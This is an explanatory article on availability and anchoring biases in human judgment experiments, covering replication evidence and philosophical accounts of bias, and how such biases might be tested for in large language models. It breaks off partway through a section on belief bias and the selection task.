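# Availability and anchoring biases, and the difficulty of finding them in large language models

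## What a cognitive bias is, and what it would mean for a language model to have one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a standard of rationality that applies to it. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, put the number of documented biases at more than 180. Availability and anchoring are among the oldest. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described both in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), a short article in the journal *Science*.

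A random word from an English text is more likely to have r as its third letter than as its first, but most people guess the opposite. This is an example of availability bias. Words like "road" come to mind more easily than words like "car", and people take this ease as a sign of how many such words there are.

In an experiment on anchoring, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that students who run out of time multiply the first few numbers and then don't adjust far enough upward from that result, which is higher when the numbers are in descending order.

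Since 2022 researchers have reported similar patterns in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and examined 20 models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. People disagree mainly about how to interpret the patterns, rather than whether they exist. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad largely accepts that the patterns exist but argues that several of the best-known ones are reasonable uses of information, which would mean that they aren't biases.

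In the blog post *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) accepts one of Talboy and Fuller's findings as a real and undesirable bias. It concerns a choice between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. People's preferences change when the description switches from how many the programmes would save to how many would die, although the programmes stay the same. Talboy and Fuller found the same change in models. Each claimed bias therefore has to be judged separately, and the judgement depends on what makes a pattern an error.

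### From heuristics to biases

Tversky and Kahneman studied errors in judgment to learn how people think. They proposed that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity by using mental shortcuts, which they called heuristics. These shortcuts are usually useful. For example, judging the size of a class by how quickly examples come to mind often works, because examples of large classes do tend to come to mind faster than examples of small ones. It is therefore hard to tell from a correct answer whether someone used a heuristic. Someone who correctly judges that more English words begin with s than with x may have used a shortcut, remembered a fact, or reasoned from the thickness of dictionary sections.

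Their own comparison was with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, and this rule has some validity because, in any one scene, more distant objects look less sharp. But people overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is very good. Someone who paced out the distance would not make these particular errors, so the errors are evidence that people use the rule.

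A question about committees shows how specific such a prediction can be. How many different committees of two can ten people form, and how many of eight? The numbers are equal, because every choice of two members leaves a group of eight outside:

$$\binom{10}{2} = \binom{10}{8} = 45$$

Someone who knows the formula will see that ten people can form as many committees of eight as of two, and someone guessing blindly has no reason to favour either size. But small committees are much easier to picture. Ten people can be split into five separate pairs, but not even two separate groups of eight. If people judge the number of committees by how easily they can construct them, their estimates should fall as the committees get bigger. The median estimate did fall, from 70 for committees of two to 20 for committees of eight.

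The heuristics and biases programme, which grew out of this work, relies on that inference from a characteristic error to the shortcut that would produce it. The subtitle of the 1974 article is "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty." The inference is only as strong as the case against other possible causes of the error, and for anchoring that case turned out to be weak. According to Thorstad, researchers tried for two decades to trace people's thinking step by step and found no sign of gradual adjustment in the early experiments, including the one in which a spun wheel supplied the starting number.

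Meanwhile researchers had begun to collect biases for their own sake. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2003) recalls that he and Tversky had identified biases either as systematic errors about known quantities or as mismatches between intuitive judgments and the principles of probability theory or statistics. Neither method requires naming a heuristic, and a psychologist can document a bias thoroughly without knowing what causes it. Kahneman also mentions a standing complaint from economists, which he thought only partly justified, that psychologists list errors without offering a coherent alternative to the rational model.

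The meaning of "heuristic" also changed gradually as the list of heuristics and biases grew, as Keren and Teigen observe in the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (2004). Kahneman, working with the psychologist Shane Frederick, later defined a heuristic as a substitution, in which someone who has to assess one attribute assesses another that comes to mind more readily. He illustrates it with a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The answers barely correlated (0.12) when the happiness question came first. The correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because students answered the happiness question with their feelings about their love lives. Availability fits this definition well, since people use ease of recall to judge frequency. Anchoring fits less well, because an anchor,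 the value that someone considers before giving an estimate, is usually already a value of the quantity in question.

### Pattern, error and process

A report of "anchoring bias" can refer to a pattern in estimates, an error, or the process that produces the pattern. Suppose that buyers offer more for a house when its asking price is higher. Their estimates have shifted towards the anchor, which is an anchoring effect. Some shift is reasonable, because sellers tend to know about their houses and the asking price is therefore evidence of a house's value. The shift is an anchoring bias only if it is larger than that evidence justifies. The buyers may have started at the asking price and worked down, or the price may have brought similarly priced houses to mind, and their offers alone will seldom show which process occurred.

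Calling the shift an error requires a standard of how people ought to judge, which philosophers call a norm. The philosopher Thomas Kelly bases his account of bias on norms. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, quotes his definition of bias as a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness". "Systematic" rules out random slips. "Genuine" matters because researchers disagree about which standard is the right one. Kahneman describes biases as what separates people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones "assumed in rational-agent models". Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reply that this standard is too narrow, and if they are right about a given case, departing from it is not an error.

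Kelly's account also faces apparent counterexamples. A review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for collisions that are the defender's fault, and does so equally often against both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly generally answers such cases by saying that he is offering a sharpened concept for theoretical use, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. Research on cognitive bias needs the same freedom, because it counts anchoring as a bias even though anchoring favours no side.

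The reviewer's other objection matters more for language models. People who followed their evidence and concluded that the sun circles the earth were wrong, but they weren't biased. If the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, a false answer alone doesn't show that anyone has violated it. A model that has learned from misleading text may likewise be wrong without being biased.

Other uses of the word imply no criticism. Johnson defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. For instance, people can see a flat pattern of shading as a bump or a hollow because human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above. Computer scientists similarly use "inductive bias" to mean the assumptions that a learning program needs to generalize to new cases. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* replies to Johnson that many standard examples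 of bias do not involve questions that the evidence leaves open.

Statisticians have yet another meaning. For them the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average estimate and the true value, and it is one part of the expected error:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Variance here is how much the estimates change from one sample of data to the next. Accepting some bias can reduce variance and so make the estimates more accurate. A scout who has watched a new player for three games and predicts something close to the league average is biased in this sense, but will often be more accurate than a scout who trusts the three games. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this reasoning in *Homo Heuristicus* to argue that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one.

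Thorstad uses "bias" in its critical sense, mainly because the people who allege biases in language models do. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, who looked for anchoring in language models that write code, define biases as systematic deviations from rational judgment, so a finding of harmless bias would not support their charge.

### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, the system draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. *Cognitive biases in large language models*, an early Alignment Forum post with nearly the same title as Thorstad's paper, describes a test that used this process. Five small models received a question designed to elicit a bias and repeatedly generated 50 further tokens.

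The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as labeled medical sentences or conversations that people have rated. The prompt, the text a user supplies afterwards, changes the calculation but not the parameters. It may contain worked examples (a few questions with their answers), and the model tends to continue their pattern. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so that the answer depends on both the question and those steps.

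Everything in a prompt can change the probabilities a language model computes, and a model that ignored its prompt would be useless, so it is unsurprising when a number in the prompt shifts an estimate. This makes testing for bias difficult, because the shift alone is little evidence of error. How often something appears in the training text also affects the output. This somewhat resembles availability, though nothing in the calculation obviously corresponds to a person's feeling that a memory came easily.

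In other respects, models are easier to study than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts. Where developers expose the token probabilities, the researcher can also see shifts that don't show up in the answers. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 60 percent and "50" a probability of 10 percent, and that mentioning a high number changes these to 45 and 30 percent. The most likely answer is still 30, but the anchor has had an effect. A reasoning model's written steps may offer further evidence of how it reached an answer, but they don't necessarily match the computation that produced it.

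Thorstad borrows Johnson's distinction between four components of bias. A bias-input, such as a biased belief, combines with a bias-construct, such as a stereotype. The bias-construct consists of the relevant states and processes inside whoever is judging. The result is a bias-output, the biased judgment, and a bias-act is what someone does because of that judgment. In a language model, unrepresentative training data would be a bias-input, the model's internal states and computation would be the bias-construct, and its answers would be the bias-outputs. If a bank turned down a loan because of such an answer, the refusal would be a bias-act.

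Thorstad sets inputs aside because the need for representative data is already familiar, and acts because most studies don't examine the decisions based on a model's answers. That leaves outputs and constructs. Philosophers who hold that language models only simulate reasoning can set constructs aside too and ask only about outputs.

### The surrogate account

If a bias violates a norm, only something subject to norms can have one. A thermostat that reads two degrees high is faulty, but nobody would call it irrational. On many philosophical views, language models are not subject to norms either, since they may lack consciousness, unified agency, voluntary control or any real understanding of norms.

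Thorstad proposes a surrogate account, in which a pattern in a model counts as a cognitive bias if the same pattern would be a bias in a person. Suppose people recall more women than men from a list that has more men overall but more famous women, and suppose this is a real availability bias. A model that gives the same answer about the same list under similar conditions then has the bias too. Researchers can therefore run the test and argue about the result without first deciding whether norms bind the model.

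The requirement of "similar conditions" is hard to meet, because a person in that experiment has to remember the names, while a model may have the whole list in its prompt when it answers.

The account would also fail if language models were subject to norms radically different from human ones, because comparing a model with a person would then apply the wrong standard. Thorstad replies that searching for human biases in models would then be pointless too. This reply answers those who allege that models have such biases, but it leaves open whether human norms suit machines.

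Under the surrogate account, any defence of people's apparent biases also applies to models. Philosophers and psychologists have spent decades on what Thorstad calls a vindicatory approach, which tries to show that an apparent bias is rational once the task, the standard or the environment is properly described. If buyers who take an asking price into account are reasoning well, so is a model that gives it the same weight in the same circumstances. Anyone who wants to call the model biased would first have to show that the buyers are reasoning badly.

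## What experiments on people show about availability and anchoring

Calling a model's answer biased because the same answer would be a bias in a person relies heavily on the experiments with people, which have a mixed record. The best-known demonstrations of availability have replicated, but an influential explanation of them has held up poorly. Anchoring effects are among the largest in psychology, but they tend to shrink when the anchor is plainly irrelevant.

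### Famous names and the letter K

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, used four recorded lists of 39 names, read at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Nixon counted as famous, Lana Turner and William Fulbright as less famous. After listening, 99 people said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down every name they could remember. On average, they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

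The recall figures show how the error could arise. Listeners recalled about 65 percent of the famous names and 42 percent of the others, so someone who judges each group by how many of its names come back is comparing

$$19 \times 0.65 \approx 12.3 \quad \text{with} \quad 20 \times 0.42 = 8.4$$

and picks the wrong group. With 10 famous names and 29 less famous ones, the same recall rates would have produced about 6.5 and 12.2 names, and the same rule would have given the right answer. The rule fails when two groups differ more in how memorable they are than in size. Tversky and Kahneman built their lists that way to expose it.

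They chose the letters for their other well-known task with the same aim. In words of three or more letters, eight English consonants appear more often in third place than in first, and the experiment used five of them (K, L, N, R and V). Of 152 participants, 105 thought the first position was more likely for most of the five letters, and 47 thought the third was. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. But a typical text has twice as many words with K in third place as in first. "First" is the right answer for most consonants, though, so a person who always gave it would do fairly well outside the experiment.

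Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the letter task with about 2,900 people in *Many Labs 3* (2016). FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as successful and reports that the average judgment leaned towards the first position by half a standard deviation.

It is less clear that availability causes the error. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?* (1998), Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked German speakers about a wider range of letters. Participants' judgments followed the true frequencies but varied less than they did. Neither the number of words people could produce nor how quickly they produced them predicted the judgments well. People may have a rough sense of letter frequencies that is biased towards the average. Since most consonants are more common in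 the first position, an estimate for K that was biased towards the typical consonant would also favour the first position, even if people did not search for words.

The wording of a question can also determine which heuristic people use. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol per row. Paths with exactly one O are the most common kind:

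$$P(\text{one O}) = 6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.40, \qquad P(\text{no O}) = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.33$$

But 54 of the 73 thought there were more paths with no O than with one, presumably because a path made only of X's is the easiest to trace. Other participants got the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw a card from a deck that is five-sixths X's. Of these 82 people, 71 correctly judged that five X's and one O would come up more often than six X's. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the card players had no individual paths to look at and judged by resemblance, since a hand with one O looks more like the deck. Rewriting a classic question, for people or for a model, may change the heuristic it tests.

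### Felt ease or remembered examples

Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as the ease with which examples come to mind, and people are good at judging this ease in advance. In one experiment, 28 participants had seven seconds to predict how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average predictions correlated 0.93 with the average numbers people named.

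The famous-names experiment doesn't show whether listeners relied on subjective availability, the felt ease of remembering the famous names, or on objective availability, the names they actually retrieved. A listener who remembers a dozen women and eight men could conclude that the list had more women without noticing how easily the names came to mind. The psychologist Shelley Taylor observed that the second explanation makes the heuristic rather trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

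Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge by what they remember or by how easily they remember it. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or else unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. If people judge by what they remember, those who describe twelve assertive occasions should rate themselves as more assertive than those who describe six. If they judge by ease, those who describe twelve should rate themselves as less assertive, because twelve examples are hard to find and six are easy.

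The students' ratings depended on how easily they could recall examples. Those who described six occasions when they had been assertive rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on average, while those who described twelve rated it at 5.2. For unassertive occasions, the averages were 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. So students who had described twelve unassertive occasions rated themselves as more assertive than students who had described twelve assertive ones.

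One worry was that people who need twelve examples end up including feeble ones. In a second experiment, with 158 students, two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the lists and found those from the longer lists at least as good. A third experiment gave participants another explanation for their feelings. They heard meditation music while they wrote, and the experimenters told them that it made assertive (or unassertive) memories easier to recall. Someone who recalled six assertive occasions with ease could then credit the music. The average self-ratings, this time on a nine-point scale, were:

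| Occasions recalled | Music doesn't explain the ease or difficulty | Music explains it away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The earlier pattern returned when the music couldn't explain how easy or hard recall felt, and reversed when it could. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people treat ease of recall as information, but stop trusting it when they think something else, such as music, caused it.

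The statistics were weak, though. The key result of the first experiment fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment had only nine or ten people in each group, and they did not find coming up with twelve examples significantly harder than coming up with six.

Hundreds of experiments followed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect*, combined 263 of them. In conditions meant to reproduce the standard effect, the average correlation between the length of the list and the judgment was 0.25. Two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.19. They also used participants' own ratings of difficulty to divide the effect into two parts:

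$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c'$$

Here *a* is the effect of the instructions on felt ease, *b* is the link between felt ease and the judgment, and *c′* is the effect of the instructions on the judgment that doesn't pass through felt ease. Even on this favourable reading, felt ease accounted for only a third to a half of the total effect.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, reanalysed the same data in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021). He found that seven data points with fewer than ten participants each had raised the estimate. Six of them came from one dissertation on 198 children, which had entered the data as a set of tiny studies. When he gave larger samples more weight, the estimated effect fell to 0.006. Schimmack also collected a separate set of 128 published tests, of which 83 percent were significant. He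 estimates that only 8 percent would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, so new experiments with large samples are better evidence. David Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated the assertiveness study with 1,323 people and found no effect. Groncki and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also found no effect when they repeated it with 661 people, or in three further experiments on eyewitnesses' confidence. In three of their four experiments, participants did find the task meant to be harder more difficult, but the difficulty had no detectable influence on their conclusions.

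The feeling of ease may still matter where people have no settled opinion. Schimmack points to some stronger results on how expensive people think a shop is after recalling a few or many of its cheap products. Most people already have a view of their own assertiveness, which made it hard to shift. But there is now little evidence for the general claim that people judge by the feeling of ease, while the effects of fame and letter position on frequency judgments remain. Language models have no obvious counterpart to the feeling of ease, but this is less of an obstacle to comparing them with people if it has little effect on people's judgments.

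### When the most available answer is a good guess

Frequent things are generally easier to remember, as Tversky and Kahneman noted from the start. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2008) tested a related rule in *Fluency Heuristic*. When people recognise the names of two cities or companies, the one whose name they recognise faster tends to be larger. The advantage over chance is modest, but the rule takes almost no effort to use.

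Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question could use a similar rule and pick the option they have met most often. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *The Role of the Availability Heuristic in Multiple-Choice Answering Behaviour*, tested how well this would work on about 2,400 questions, most of them from university courses in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and from a public collection of science questions. They used Wikipedia as a stand-in for students' memories. For each question, a program retrieved passages related to the answer options, without using the question itself, and assigned each passage to the option closest to it in meaning. An option with more passages counted as more available. For example, if the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, most passages will be about Paris, whatever the question was.

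In the first version of the paper, always choosing the most available option would have beaten random guessing by 13.5 to 32.9 percentage points, but in the June 2026 revision the gain fell to between 0.9 and 9.0 points. The rule does better when the search takes the question into account. This is closer to what a student does, since a question about African capitals brings Antananarivo to mind more readily than the options alone would. In the revised figures for four-option biopsychology questions, the correct answer was the most prevalent option in such searches 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

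Counting passages is a limited measure of human memory. The wrong options that students chose most often were no more prevalent in Wikipedia than those they seldom chose. Zotos and colleagues also found that people did not recognise the options more common in text more readily. Writers tend to leave out what everyone knows. For instance, "green banana" is several times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, although most bananas people see are yellow.

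Relying on availability is therefore not an error in itself. A student who has no other information is right to pick the familiar option, even if the gain is small. The listeners in the famous-names experiment are easier to criticise, because they knew which names were famous and could have allowed for famous names being easier to remember. But they may not have been able to do so accurately after hearing 39 names in 78 seconds.

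### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In the most famous anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that they had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

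The anchoring index expresses such a result as a fraction. It divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference to the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) introduced the anchoring index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, along with a method for choosing anchors. They asked a calibration group to estimate 15 quantities without any anchor. For each quantity, they used the 15th and 85th percentiles of these estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants. This makes questions about feet, years and populations comparable, because every anchor is equally extreme relative to what people already believe.

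The average index was 0.49, but it varied widely between questions. The anchors for the height of Mount Everest were 2,000 and 45,500 feet, and the median estimates were 8,000 and 42,550 feet, which gives an index of 0.79. The index for the top speed of a house cat was only 0.13. Each anchor's effect can also be measured separately, by dividing the shift away from the calibration group's unanchored median by the distance from that median to the anchor. On this measure, the high anchors had a stronger effect than the low ones.

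It helps to treat an estimate *E* as a weighted average of what someone believed beforehand, *B*, and the anchor, *A*:

$$E = (1 - w)B + wA$$

The index then equals the weight *w*. Some weight is justified whenever the anchor carries information. If the errors in *B* and *A* are independent and follow bell curves, the weight that makes the estimate most accurate is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

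where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the error in the person's own belief and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance of the error in the anchor. A person who knows little, and hears a number from someone who knows a lot, should move most of the way towards it. The anchoring effect is *w*, and the anchoring bias is the excess of *w* over *w\**.

If participants believed the wheel was fair, its number carried no information about the United Nations, so *w\** is zero and the whole index of 0.36 is bias. The Everest result is harder to judge because those participants did not see a wheel produce the number, and people who have little idea of the mountain's height may reasonably suppose that the 45,500 feet mentioned in the question is related to the answer.

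### How an anchor moves an estimate

On Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start at the anchor, see that it is wrong, and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks that Africa's share lies between 25 and 45 percent will stop near 25 when starting from 10 and near 45 when starting from 65. People adjust too little because they stop at the near edge of the plausible range.

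If people answer by adjusting from the anchor, those who try harder should adjust further, and those who think aloud should mention some of the steps. For a long time, experiments found little support for either prediction. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) offered a prize for accuracy and warned participants about anchoring, but the anchors still influenced their answers.

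Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suspected that researchers had been studying the wrong anchors. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they asked Americans questions such as when George Washington became president (1789). Many people think first of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward from it because they know it is too early. When participants were asked to think aloud, most of those who had come up with their own anchor described adjusting from it, but few did when the experimenter had supplied the number.

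In another experiment, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering. Nodding, which people associate with agreement, made them settle for values closer to anchors they had generated themselves, but not to anchors the experimenter had given them. The students in the five-second multiplication task worked out their own starting numbers, so those anchors probably count as self-generated too, like the ones in the question about Washington's presidency.

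Anchoring on numbers supplied from outside needed a different explanation. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler (1997) proposed one called selective accessibility. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first considers whether it might cost about that much, which brings expensive cars to mind. Those cars are still easy to recall when the person is then asked for an estimate, so the estimate comes out high. The person doesn't adjust from the anchor. It changes what is available in memory, which makes this kind of anchoring partly an availability effect.

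Mussweiler and Strack later tested the middle step directly. People recognised the names of expensive makes as words faster after a high anchor for the price of a car, and the names of cheap makes faster after a low one. In the original experiments, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin also had a strong effect on estimates of its height and a much weaker one on estimates of its width. This fits the idea that the anchor prompts thoughts about a very tall gate, which are mainly relevant to its height. If people had only kept the number in mind, it should have affected both estimates about equally.

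Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argue in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* that an anchor can change the number people give without changing their belief about the thing they are judging. People who have just estimated the weight of a raccoon give a lower figure for a giraffe. On Frederick and Mochon's account, they picture the same giraffe as they otherwise would, but 1,000 pounds sounds heavier after the raccoon's few pounds, so a smaller number seems enough to describe it. As the theory predicts, the effect largely disappeared when participants judged the second animal on a different scale.

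The fourth account returns to adjustment and concerns how much of it is sensible. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman (2018), in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, model a person who starts from an anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change, usually keeping it if the new value is more plausible. Each step takes time, and later steps reduce the error less than earlier ones. Suppose that an initial guess is off by 100, that each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and that a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least 5 units. The first step removes 20 units and the second 16. The seventh removes 5.2, but the eighth would remove only 4.2, so the person should stop after seven steps, with an error of about 21 in the direction of the anchor.

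On this account, people should adjust further from an anchor when the penalty for errors is higher, and less when the penalty for taking time is higher. Lieder and colleagues tested this in a companion paper, *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), using a task that varied the two penalties independently. Participants adjusted as predicted, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenter.

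That result blurs the distinction that Epley and Gilovich drew. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, by Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010), blurs it further. Its experiments found that incentives do make people move further from a supplied anchor if they know which direction to move in. Someone who is unsure whether the answer is above or below the anchor may try hard but move back and forth, which leaves the average estimate about where it was. The early failures to find adjustment are therefore weaker evidence against it than they seemed.

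More than one of these processes probably occurs. Which one is at work affects whether people are being irrational, because stopping early to save effort can be reasonable, while searching memory for one-sided evidence usually isn't.

### Asking prices as evidence

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) took anchoring out of the laboratory in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*. Students and professional estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, visited a house and received a thick packet of information about it. The packets were the same apart from the asking price. With an asking price of $65,900, the agents valued the house at $67,811 on average, and with an asking price of $83,900 they valued it at $75,190. Their anchoring index was therefore

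$$\frac{75{,}190 - 67{,}811}{83{,}900 - 65{,}900} \approx 0.41$$

The students' was 0.48. Few of the agents mentioned the asking price when they described how they had reached their figures.

An asking price, unlike the number from a spun wheel, is evidence of what a house is worth, so this result doesn't prove that even experts fall for anchors, as people often claim. By the formula for *w\**, a weight of 0.41 is exactly right for an agent who thinks, plausibly, that asking prices are a little less reliable than a personal inspection, with a typical error about 1.2 times as large. The agents had no way of knowing that the experimenters had made the prices up.

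The formula assumes that the two sources err independently. If the seller's price reflects the same kitchen and neighbouring sales that the agent has already considered, giving it 41 percent of the weight counts some of the evidence twice. To show an anchoring bias here, Northcraft and Neale would have needed to know how well asking prices in Tucson predicted value for someone who had already seen the house. They did show that the agents had little insight into their own valuations. An agent who claims to ignore the asking price, but whose valuation shifts by two-fifths of any change in it, is wrong about how they reached the valuation, though the valuation itself may still be sound.

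*Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, describes a study by Birte Englich and Mussweiler (2001) in which the prosecution's sentencing demand influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A prosecutor's demand may reflect real knowledge of the case and of usual practice, so Englich and Mussweiler also attributed the demand to someone with no legal expertise. It still had an effect, and being influenced by a non-expert's demand is much harder to justify.

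### Which anchoring effects hold up

Questions in the style of Jacowitz and Kahneman replicate well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants, Richard Klein and colleagues included four of them, including the height of Everest and the population of Chicago. All four produced large effects.

The published literature as a whole also shows anchoring. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. On average, estimates in the high-anchor groups were about 0.83 standard deviations above those in the low-anchor groups. The difference remained large after they corrected for extensive publication bias. But the effect varied considerably between studies, and around 94 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between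 the studies rather than chance.

Schley and Weingarten report reduced or absent effects for random anchors, for anchors on a different dimension from the answer, and for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but never compare with anything. These anchors have the least value as evidence, so part of the large average effect must come from experiments in which some movement towards the anchor was reasonable. The wheel of fortune experiment, the clearest demonstration of an error, used random anchors and therefore belongs to a group with weaker results.

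Experiments on how anchors affect what people will pay have also had mixed results. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price before bidding for wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students with above-median numbers bid 57 to 107 percent more than the rest. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects in the similar experiments they ran for *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012).

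The evidence for anchoring is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers unrelated to the question. Clayton Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. In *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), published on Replication Index, Schimmack concludes that such effects don't hold up. David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Schimmack does not extend this conclusion to anchors that concern the question. For example, a price of five million dollars for the world's most expensive car can still raise estimates for a new BMW.

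In *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (2022), Lukas Röseler and colleagues published the raw data from 96 anchoring studies, so much of this literature can now be reanalysed estimate by estimate. Researchers had long compared susceptibility to anchoring with intelligence, personality and mood, hoping to learn who is most easily anchored. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined the measures of susceptibility using more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found them unreliable. A person who follows the anchor closely on one question may well ignore it on the next, so these scores are a poor guide to any individual's susceptibility. The human benchmark for anchoring is a difference between groups, and it depends heavily on the question and on where the anchor came from.

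## Why knowledge effects are easier to reproduce in language models

Anchoring effects vary so much in size between questions that it is hard to know what a language model would have to do to match people. Knowledge effects are easier to test. A knowledge effect occurs when prior knowledge influences reasoning in a way that classical logic does not justify. An experimenter can look for one by keeping the logical form of a problem fixed and changing its subject matter.

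### Belief bias and the selection task

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether one believes its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument "No flowers are reptiles, and all reptiles are animals, so no flowers are animals" has a true conclusion but is invalid, as replacing "flowers" with "dogs" shows. A valid argument can also have an absurd conclusion, as in "No flowers are animals, and all reptiles are flowers, so no reptiles are animals." In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were valid. They rejected most arguments with unbelievable conclusions, although validity made more difference to those judgments.

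The psychologist Peter Wason devised the other standard example, the selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must choose which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The logical answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 can break the rule. The 3 is irrelevant because the rule allows any letter on its back. For a rule of the form "if p, then q", the cards to turn over are p and not-q.

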